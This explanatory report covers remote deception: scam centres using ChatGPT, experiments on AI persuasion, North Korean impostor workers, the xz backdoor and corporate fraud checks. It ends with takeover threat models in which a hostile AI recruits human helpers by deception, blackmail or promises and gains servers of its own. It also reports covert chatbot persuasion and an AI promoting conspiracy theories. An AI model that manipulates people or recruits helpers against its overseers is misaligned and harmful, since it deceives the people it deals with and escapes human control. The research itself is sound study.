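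OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and workers may exaggerate to please their supervisors. If the network took $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month, each would have lost about $500. These figures are guesses within OpenAI's ranges, but they suggest losses far below the $40,000 average in romance fraud complaints to the FBI.

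Other Cambodian networks used AI mainly for language. One posed as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims, and most often asked ChatGPT to translate its messages, sometimes in the style of a lawyer. A separate OpenAI report describes another network, near the city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to support false identities and to write and translate messages.

OpenAI doubts that AI-written text determined how well these operations did. In the Date Bait case, it thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded. OpenAI has an interest in playing down its product's part in crime, but the point is reasonable. Even a chatbot that is excellent at winning trust can only do so if people reply, and most people ignore messages from strangers.

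### Why people still handle the money

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers reserve the final stage for their most skilled staff. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. Whoever runs it must notice when a victim hesitates, answer objections at once and keep the fake investment platform consistent with the story. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that an AI would do the job badly. No experiment has tested this stage, because researchers can't ethically let an AI take people's savings.

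If AI took over the earlier stages, the senior staff might become the bottleneck. In the Myanmar division, about 40 people did everything except find and befriend targets. Doubling the number of trusting victims would double the work for those who handled the investments, so managers would have a strong reason to automate part of that job too, as the mentors in Cambodia had already begun to do.

Cost is the other reason centres keep human workers. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than an AI model. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that the centres also collect ransoms for their workers, and one interviewee's family had paid $40,000. A centre that replaced its captives with software would lose that income.

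An AI's better results could outweigh its extra cost. The AI in the experiment got about 2.5 times as much compliance as the human. If the same ratio held in a real fraud, a centre using AI could spend up to 2.5 times as much on each target and still earn as much per dollar spent. The experiment's limits make that a generous assumption, but AI has also become much cheaper to run since the interviews began.

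Automation would reduce the demand for trafficked workers, but it could also make the fraud harder to find. Erin West, a former prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that investigators learn what the gangs are doing mainly through the large compounds. An automated operation could fit in a two-bedroom flat, with no captives to escape and describe it.

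## Can a remote correspondent change what people believe?

A fraudster mostly needs people to believe claims about himself, such as that he is rich, in love or stuck abroad. Changing their opinions on taxes, vaccines or a war is a different task, because they may already hold a view and can hear others elsewhere. Researchers now study such changes of opinion mainly with AI, since a language model can argue with thousands of people under controlled conditions. They use "persuasion" to mean any change of opinion a conversation produces, even if some of the arguments were false.

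### Changing a mind and getting a signature

Suppose Tom wants Maria to sign a petition for nuclear disarmament. If she opposes disarmament, he has to change her mind. If she already supports it, he only has to get her to act, and a better argument may not help.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured opinions and actions separately. Some participants talked for about seven minutes to an AI that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions, and others talked to an AI about something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

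How much a conversation changed people's opinions had little to do with how much it increased petition signing. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, an AI that concentrated on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies tested. Getting people to plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments, much like the foot-in-the-door technique, raised it by 20.6. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had.

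The researchers compared so few conditions that they could have missed a modest correlation. Signing a petition also takes very little effort. But the result fits the case of Jean Booth, who sent money to a man she no longer really believed in.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at arguing. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

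The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose which proposals everyone would argue for. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | None | 4.7 |
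| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the proposals a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 hours more with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | – | – | About 9.7 |
| AI | – | – | 13 to 14 |

During the coaching, debaters could argue with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was not statistically significant. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual human who did better than the AI's average.

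The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly their length and pace. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

If Tom were an AI posing as a person, he would have to give up most of his advantage in any one conversation, because an instant 300-word reply would make Maria wonder whether he was human. He would still argue about as well as a coached debate champion, and he could make up some of the lost advantage by writing every day.

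In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with 18 canvassers hired from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity after a text conversation. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

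The canvassers could not be seen or heard, and the chat system stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while the other person was writing. The AI's lead might therefore be smaller against canvassers on a doorstep. The participants were also giving away money that the researchers had just given them, as in the trust game, and could lose no more than £1. So the experiment shows that an AI can get people to give a little more by text than experienced fundraisers can, but it provides very little evidence about whether people would hand over their savings.

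### What makes an AI persuasive?

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested which features of an AI affect how persuasive it is. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Their opinions typically shifted by around 9 points, and the table shows how much several changes added to that shift.

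| Change | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Training openly available models to pick the most persuasive of several replies | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
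| Giving the AI information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained a model after building it could matter more than its size. With extra training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a criminal or a government would not need the largest model to persuade people.

Personalisation made surprisingly little difference, given how often people worry about propaganda tailored to the individual. But the AI knew only things like a participant's age, politics and starting opinion. Tom knows that Maria's father is in hospital and what she is afraid of, and the experiment didn't measure how much that kind of knowledge would help him.

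Telling the AI to appeal to people's moral values, or to ask about their experiences and listen, worked worse than just telling it to be persuasive. The best predictor of its success was the number of checkable claims it made, with each additional claim associated with an average of 0.3 more points of persuasion. This is only a correlation, but the comparison with debaters supports it. When the researchers slowed the AI, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood dropped by only 7.

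More claims may make it more likely that one will appeal to the listener, or people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

An AI is less persuasive when people's minds are made up. In one American experiment before the 2024 election, an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. That is much less than the shifts on policy, but about four times the average effect of a political advertisement. In the same researchers' experiments in Canada and Poland, voters moved by about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*.

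### Does accuracy fall as persuasion rises?

A remote correspondent often changes what people believe. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, fact-checks rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

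The false claims may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded no better. A model that has to produce many facts probably runs out of true ones. In the comparison with debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied, as we would expect from Levine's research on lie detection.

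False claims matter more when they support a false conclusion. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. This was hopeful because many psychologists had thought such beliefs were nearly immune to evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether an AI could also increase belief. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

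| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AI was not told to be accurate, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them. People also found it more collaborative when it argued for a theory, and trusted AI more afterwards. Telling it to be accurate reduced its ability to promote the theories by almost two-thirds, but barely changed its ability to refute them. These results are compatible with the political ones. Plenty of true facts support each side of an argument about taxes, so a persuader has little need to invent any, but few true facts support a false theory.

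The participants had picked theories they were undecided about, so the AI didn't have to overturn a firm belief. Mercier could fairly say that people should be easiest to persuade in such cases. The new beliefs were also easy to correct. After a second conversation, in which an AI explained that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, before anyone had grown fond of the AI that had misled them.

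### How long does persuasion last?

Most of the persuasive effect fades, but some of it lasts for months. One month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Five to ten months after the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

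The effect on giving did not seem to last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers did not detect more giving among those who had talked to the AI or a canvasser than among the others.

These effects come from a single conversation with a stranger. A correspondent can return to the subject whenever an opinion starts to revert, which might make the change last. The obvious test is to expose people to the same argument repeatedly over a long period.

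### Eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to doing that. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an unmodified chatbot for the whole period, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

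Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 after the open conversation. The 1-point shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the researchers could just detect an effect on their finer scale.

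People rarely saw the arguments, which partly explains the gap. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the users it was meant to persuade, and 40% of those users never saw it do so, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But low exposure can't explain the whole gap. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

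Timing also exaggerates the open conversation's advantage, because people gave their opinions immediately after it but might have seen a covert argument weeks before giving theirs. If 40% of the open effect remained after a month, as in the 2025 experiments, it would drop to about 0.14, which is still four times the covert effect.

Neither the subject nor the models' ability explains the result. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so opinions on abortion or immigration would probably have been harder to change. In a separate test, the same two models moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when they argued about basic income directly.

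The most likely remaining reason is that the chatbot never fully made its case. It had instructions to add a sentence or two in passing, and it wrote a median of 54 words naming basic income in each conversation where it raised the subject, compared with 212 in the open one. A user who wants help with a household budget also has little reason to think hard about a remark on government policy, though the experiment didn't measure attention. If people are persuaded by checkable claims, a hint contains too few of them to have much effect.

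Even with such mild hints, users were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. Persuasion seems harder to hide as it gets stronger, at least for an assistant that people use to get things done.

### Does a relationship make people easier to persuade?

As a friend, Tom can bring up basic income during his word game with Maria and spend a whole evening on it, whereas an assistant that raised it unprompted would seem to be malfunctioning. Maria may also give Tom's opinion more weight because she likes him. No study settles whether a bond makes people easier to persuade, though it seems obvious that it would.

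Most of the large experiments used strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their AI might not beat a person the audience already knows and trusts, and cite research in which texts from friends were unusually effective at getting Americans to vote. But that research was about whether people voted, not what they believed, and many of them presumably needed a reminder more than an argument.

Kirk and colleagues' study was well suited to this question because participants talked to an AI every weekday for a month, and half of them discussed politics. But they report no test of whether a relationship-seeking AI changed people's political views more than a cold one did. The relationship-seeking versions did make people more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, by about five points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no such effect. This shows that a belief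 can shift over weeks of friendly contact, but the belief was about AI itself, and the AI had been displaying emotions and claiming personal experiences. The finding doesn't establish that the same AI could change someone's mind about an unrelated subject such as taxes.

Relationship-seeking also raised people's reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, by less than three points, compared with a ten-point rise in how well people felt the AI understood them.

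Other studies suggest that familiarity and a warm manner have different effects. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it depended more on repeated contact than on whether it remembered them or knew their background. People may therefore come to feel close to a correspondent simply by exchanging messages every day, though the study did not test whether closeness made people easier to persuade on other subjects.

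Warmth alone can make a correspondent less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city's flood defences and had an AI argue against the experts' recommended budget. The plain version of the AI shifted people's confidence in the experts most. Adding either praise and emojis or explanations based on the person's job or hobbies made it less persuasive, but adding both worked about as well as adding neither. With every version, most people who had at first approved the budget changed their decision.

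Those who trusted the AI more were more persuaded, but this doesn't show that a bond helps, because Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the conversation, and people may trust an adviser because they found the advice convincing. Praise from a chatbot they have just met is also not much like friendship.

The most direct evidence comes from the trial of covert persuasion, and it is inconclusive. The views of users who had trusted the chatbot before it began to argue moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Velez and colleagues did not assign trust at random. Even if the difference is real, the effect was tiny in both groups.

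*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) usefully divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. A relationship almost certainly helps with the first. The covert chatbot failed partly because its users seldom gave it an opening, and experimenters usually have to pay people to sit through a political argument, whereas Maria reads everything Tom sends her. She could stop replying if he spent an evening lecturing her about basic income instead of playing word games, but she would probably hear him out at least once. Nobody has yet tested whether she would find the same argument more convincing from him than from a stranger.

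## Are organisations and trained professionals any harder to fool?

Maria has to judge Tom by herself. A company can ask a stranger for references, require a second signature and record what people do on its computers. But it also relies on strangers all the time, because new suppliers, clients and recruits arrive faster than anyone can get to know them.

### Swift trust

People on a film set or a short project have to depend on each other before they know each other. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) call the trust that forms in such groups "swift trust". They propose that people base it on categories rather than evidence. For example, people might trust a new colleague with money because he is an accountant and accountants are usually careful with it. They expect swift trust to form faster when people deal with each other as holders of roles, and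 to suffer when roles blur or someone behaves inconsistently. They drew these proposals from earlier writing, not from experiments.

Researchers soon looked for swift trust among people who worked together only by computer. *Is Anybody Out There?* (Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner, 1998) followed 75 teams of four to six people in different countries for eight weeks. Early on, members' trust depended most on whether they thought their teammates had integrity, and least on whether they thought their teammates cared about them. Jarvenpaa and Leidner's later case studies, *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* (1999), found that swift trust was fragile but lasted in teams whose members took the initiative and replied predictably and in detail.

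Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, compared students' trust in teammates before and after reading about how they worked. They gave 203 business students a description of three fictional teammates, then a transcript of the three at work. Before reading the transcript, students' trust depended on their general willingness to trust and on whether a teammate seemed to belong to their own group. The grouping was meaningless because it came from a fake test of how people look at pictures. Afterwards, students relied mainly on how able, honest and caring each teammate had seemed. The students were judging fictional characters, so they may act differently with real colleagues.

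The second stage normally corrects mistakes made in the first, because a colleague's laziness or incompetence soon shows. But it offers little protection against an impostor who does the job well.

### Remote workers from North Korea

For about eight years, North Korea has earned money by getting its people hired at Western companies under false identities. The worker applies as an American, using a stolen or bought identity, and the company sends a laptop to an American address. A paid helper there keeps it running alongside many others so that the worker can log in from abroad. This setup is called a laptop farm.

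Christina Chapman ran one of these farms from her home in Arizona, where investigators found 90 laptops in a 2023 raid (Gerut, 2025). The scheme used 68 stolen identities (WYSU, 2025) and deceived companies including an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology firm. A court sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison (IRS, *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, 2025). The workers brought in $17.1 million from 309 companies, or about $55,000 per company. That is less than a year's pay for most American programmers, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time.

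The arrests have not ended the practice. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, and the seizure of about 187 devices after operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Prosecutors accuse the two arrested men of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, some in cybersecurity (Greig, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, 2026). The workers have also begun to take jobs in healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News (*North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales*, 2026).

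Even KnowBe4, an American security company that teaches others to recognise fraud, hired one of these workers as a software engineer in July 2024, after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. When the new employee's laptop began to load malicious software, the company's monitoring system raised an alarm. Staff isolated the machine about 25 minutes later, and the company lost no data.

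Most of these North Korean workers want a salary, so they have good reason to behave. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes workers who used its AI, Claude, to prepare for interviews, write code and answer colleagues. About 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job. Anthropic says they seemed unable to program or write a professional email without help, yet they delivered work that satisfied their employers. Anthropic saw only what they asked Claude, so they may have been more capable than they seemed. If its account is broadly right, North Korea no longer has to train each worker for years, and employers can't tell much about who did the work from its quality.

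Employers in these cases were deceived about who they had hired, but they often got the work they paid for. A false lover, by contrast, gives the victim nothing real except attention. The hiring still did harm, because the wages helped fund a weapons programme and some workers used their access to steal data.

### Two years of useful work on xz

The person or group behind the name "Jia Tan" was much more patient. They targeted xz, a free data compression program that most Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years.

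Jia Tan sent a first small improvement in October 2021, then many more. In spring 2022, other accounts began to complain on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let someone else help run it. These accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and security researchers suspect they belonged to the same operation. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He also mentioned that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take a bigger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and was soon publishing new versions.

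One of those versions, released in February 2024, contained a hidden back door that would have let anyone with the matching key run commands on many of the computers that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. By then the back door had reached some test versions of Linux, but few of the stable versions that most organisations use.

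Collin's trust was reasonable because he had seen more than two years of competent work, which is better evidence than most employers have when they promote someone. As in romance fraud, the target was tired and short of help, and the impostor offered relief long before abusing his trust. The requests from the other accounts also made refusing seem like letting people down. However, spending more than two years to win over one person is expensive, and this operation failed within weeks of the impostor abusing Collin's trust. Security researchers suspected a government was behind it, since few criminals would wait so long to be paid.

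### Recruiters on professional networking sites

LinkedIn makes it easier for intelligence officers to find strangers with access to secrets, because many people list their employers and skills there. In 2021 the British security service MI5 said that people using false profiles had approached at least 10,000 people in Britain over five years. In 2023 its director said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000. These figures count approaches, and MI5 didn't say how many of the people approached gave anything away.

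Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, described the method when he pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020. He set up a fake consultancy and advertised jobs online. More than 400 people sent CVs, and about 90% of them were American military and government staff with security clearances. His handlers told him to find out whether possible recruits disliked their jobs, had money troubles or had children to support.

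Yeo asked recruits to write paid reports for supposed clients in Asia. This flattered them by treating them as experts, and it resembled ordinary consulting. An army officer at the Pentagon received at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo planned to ask him for classified material later, but was stopped at an airport in November 2019 before he could. Yeo had met some of his recruits in person by then, so the case is better evidence of how remote contact begins than of how far it can go by text alone.

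The sequence resembles the foot-in-the-door technique, but someone who accepts $2,000 for an essay has a financial reason to continue as well as the wish to be consistent, and may fear exposure if they stop.

Training can help people see through a cover story, but it doesn't reliably stop them from complying. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was behind on his mortgage, answered an approach on LinkedIn in February 2017 and travelled to Shanghai to meet a man who claimed to work for a think tank. Mallory later told the FBI that he had concluded the man was a Chinese intelligence officer, but he sold him secrets anyway, for about $25,000. Customs officers found $16,500 in undeclared cash in Mallory's luggage that April, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2019.

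### Familiar faces on a video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. Criminals had faked all of them using public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

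The fake callers could not hold a real conversation. They asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the call abruptly, according to the Hong Kong police. The fraud came to light about a week after the first contact, when the employee asked head office about the transaction. Asking before the first payment would have prevented the loss.

The employee responded sensibly to a suspicious email by looking for better evidence, and several familiar faces on the call seemed to provide it. In Levine's terms, the email triggered suspicion, and the call ended it. The employee had no reason to think a whole meeting could be faked, since few people had heard of such a thing in early 2024.

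A newer fraud uses recordings of real people instead. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes hackers who take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a video meeting. Each contact sees real footage of the person they know, which the hackers recorded when they deceived that person. The hackers then pretend the call has a technical fault and send a "fix" that gives them control of the contact's computer. They also record the contact and use the footage on the next target. The FBI says they stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months, mostly from people who work in technology.

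These targets thought they were dealing with someone they already knew so, unlike in Tom's case, the hackers didn't have to build a relationship. The invitation came from the friend's real account, so checking the sender's address would not have helped.

### What a single message can do

Most frauds against organisations are simpler. In business email fraud, a criminal poses as a manager, supplier or lawyer and asks for a payment or a change of bank details. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, compared with $2.77 billion in 2024. The average loss was about $123,000, three times the average for romance fraud. The higher average doesn't show that businesses are easier to fool, because they routinely make much larger payments and some of the victims were private individuals buying a house.

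Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for about $30 million, or 1% of the losses. The true share is probably higher, because victims can't always tell whether a criminal used AI to write an email. Still, this fraud was already costing $2.9 billion in 2023, and a request for a routine payment can be plausible without being exceptionally well written.

Phishing messages try to get people to click a harmful link or reveal a password, and experiments with them measure how readily people trust a single message. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent harmless imitations to 101 volunteers. An AI researched the recipients online and wrote personalised emails, and human experts wrote others. Heiding later worked with Reuters to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers. Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten different simulated attacks to about 19,500 employees of a Californian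 hospital system over eight months.

| Recipients | Message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 101 volunteers (2024) | Generic phishing email | 12% |
| | Personalised by human experts | 54% |
| | Personalised by AI alone | 54% |
| | Personalised by AI with human help | 56% |
| 108 older volunteers (2025) | Written by various chatbots | About 11% |
| About 19,500 hospital employees | Ten simulated attacks | 2% to 31%, depending on the message |

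Heiding's first experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it can't show that AI and experts are exactly equal, but personalised emails clearly did better than the generic one. In tests by Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, AI-written messages were 31% less effective than those of its own experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt benefits from alarming results, though one would expect better models to write more effective messages.

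Clicking a link also doesn't mean someone would send a payment. People click out of curiosity, and many would stop when a page asked for their password.

The hospital study is the best evidence on training, and its results are discouraging. Trained employees failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most people spent less than a minute on the training page that appeared after they clicked. The wording of the message mattered far more than training did. About 2% clicked on a notice about their email password, while 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

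Even a low rate is dangerous for a large organisation, because one mistake may be enough. If each of *n* employees clicks with probability *p*, and they act independently, the chance that at least one clicks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a click rate of 2%, a message sent to 200 employees has a 98% chance of getting at least one click. An organisation therefore has to limit what one deceived person can do, because hiring careful people won't make it safe.

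### Which checks work

A second approver is the most familiar safeguard against a fraudulent payment. If two approvers each miss one fraudulent payment in ten and judge independently, one in 100 gets past both. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, one in ten does. Many offices probably fall between these extremes, since a busy manager who has approved hundreds of honest invoices has little reason to examine the next one. Approvers who attend the same fake video call are not independent either, because the same deception can fool them both.

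Hierarchy can weaken a check further. In a study published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose printed on the label of a drug that was actually harmless. The hospital's rules forbade orders by telephone, but 21 of the nurses set out to give the drug anyway before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

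Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried something similar in 1977, but with a drug the nurses knew well, and they let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which change mattered, but professionals seem much less likely to obey a caller when they know the subject and can ask someone. A fraudster who poses as a finance chief and demands secrecy takes away the chance to ask.

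Records can expose an impostor without anyone having to doubt a colleague. Monitoring software caught KnowBe4's new employee, and a slow login exposed the back door in xz. In neither case had anyone first noticed that the person seemed dishonest. This fits Park and Levine's finding that people usually discover lies through evidence or confession. But records may seem better at catching impostors than they are, because an impostor who leaves no trace in them never becomes a known case.

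Information from other victims can help too. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. A month earlier, the FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze that account after a pensioner in Missouri was tricked into sending it $1.3 million for a house. The bank therefore queried the city's payment, and the city's own bank recalled it. Nobody at the city needed to be suspicious, but the recall depended on an earlier victim reporting the fraud.

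Strict identity checks seem to help keep out false employees. The North Koreans in Chapman's scheme also tried to get work at two American government agencies, and failed. But the FBI warns in *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) that the workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, sit interviews and even give fingerprints. An employer may therefore check a real person's identity correctly and then give the job to somebody else. The FBI advises companies to use several kinds of check and to repeat them throughout a worker's employment.

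All of this costs money and slows down honest work, so companies often skip it. Collin, who ran xz in his spare time, could not have afforded most of it. He was also the person best placed to check Jia Tan's work, but he had accepted Jia Tan's help because he had too little time.

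## How much would a strong AI need in order to exploit this trust?

Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years winning over one tired volunteer. An AI could spend that long on each of thousands of people at once, and might get a lot of help from them without being unusually persuasive. Some writers on AI risk think this would make a hostile AI very dangerous. Others think institutions would limit the damage, or somebody would notice in time.

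The argument has five premises. The table gives two grades for the evidence behind each premise: one for criminals who use AI to steal money, and one for an AI that pursues goals its developers and users never intended. The grades are separate because the criminals need much less to go right.

| Premise | Evidence for criminals using AI | Evidence for an AI with its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Some people act for correspondents they never meet | Strong | Strong if it poses as a person, weaker if people know what it is |
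| An AI can sustain such relationships at least as well as a trained person | Moderate | Moderate |
| Scale turns low success rates into many helpers | Strong | Moderate |
| Some helpers can do things that matter | Strong | Moderate |
| Exposure does not come first | Fairly strong | Weak |

Why an AI would have such aims is a separate question. The premises concern only what it could do if it had them.

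### Outnumbering people, or recruiting a few

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. He imagines AIs that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and supposes that for some reason they all cooperate against humanity.

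He assumes that developers need 10³⁰ calculations to train the first such AI, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 6% of the world's working-age population. The inputs are rough and come from a forecast in which such an AI arrives around 2036. If training took a ten-thousandth as many calculations, the same calculation gives about 32,000 copies. That is too few to rival humanity but enough to befriend many people. The Chinese studio with the fake dating apps needed only about 4,700 AI characters to write to 25,000 users.

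Karnofsky thinks the AIs would want property and servers of their own, which human allies could rent or buy for them. They might win these allies by deception, by threats, or by sincere promises to treat them well once the AIs were in charge. Even a single AI could start with a few allies and use the money it earned to run more copies of itself. He also describes routes that need no allies, so his conclusion could hold even if AIs were bad at recruiting people.

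Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They make this argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. They compare the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. This comparison slightly overstates the AI's position, since a jailed boss already has a gang and a reputation.

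Yudkowsky and Soares point to the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as evidence that people would respond, even though that model wasn't trying to recruit anyone. They also mention a language model that unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But a helper who risks a job or a prison sentence needs a much stronger reason than wanting a chatbot back or hoping to see a parade.

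### Would people help a machine?

Some people act on behalf of correspondents they have never met. Jean Booth, for example, sent one more than $90,000. A chatbot that poses as a person can exploit the same tendency, whether a criminal gave it the task or it chose the task itself.

There is less evidence about people who know that they are helping an AI. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that some people already do so to their own detriment. It cites "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop during long conversations with a chatbot, and says that some of those affected have ruined their lives on behalf of a chatbot's persona. Such cases seem to be rare, though an AI with hundreds of millions of users would still encounter some. But people with delusions may be poorly suited to tasks that require care and discretion.

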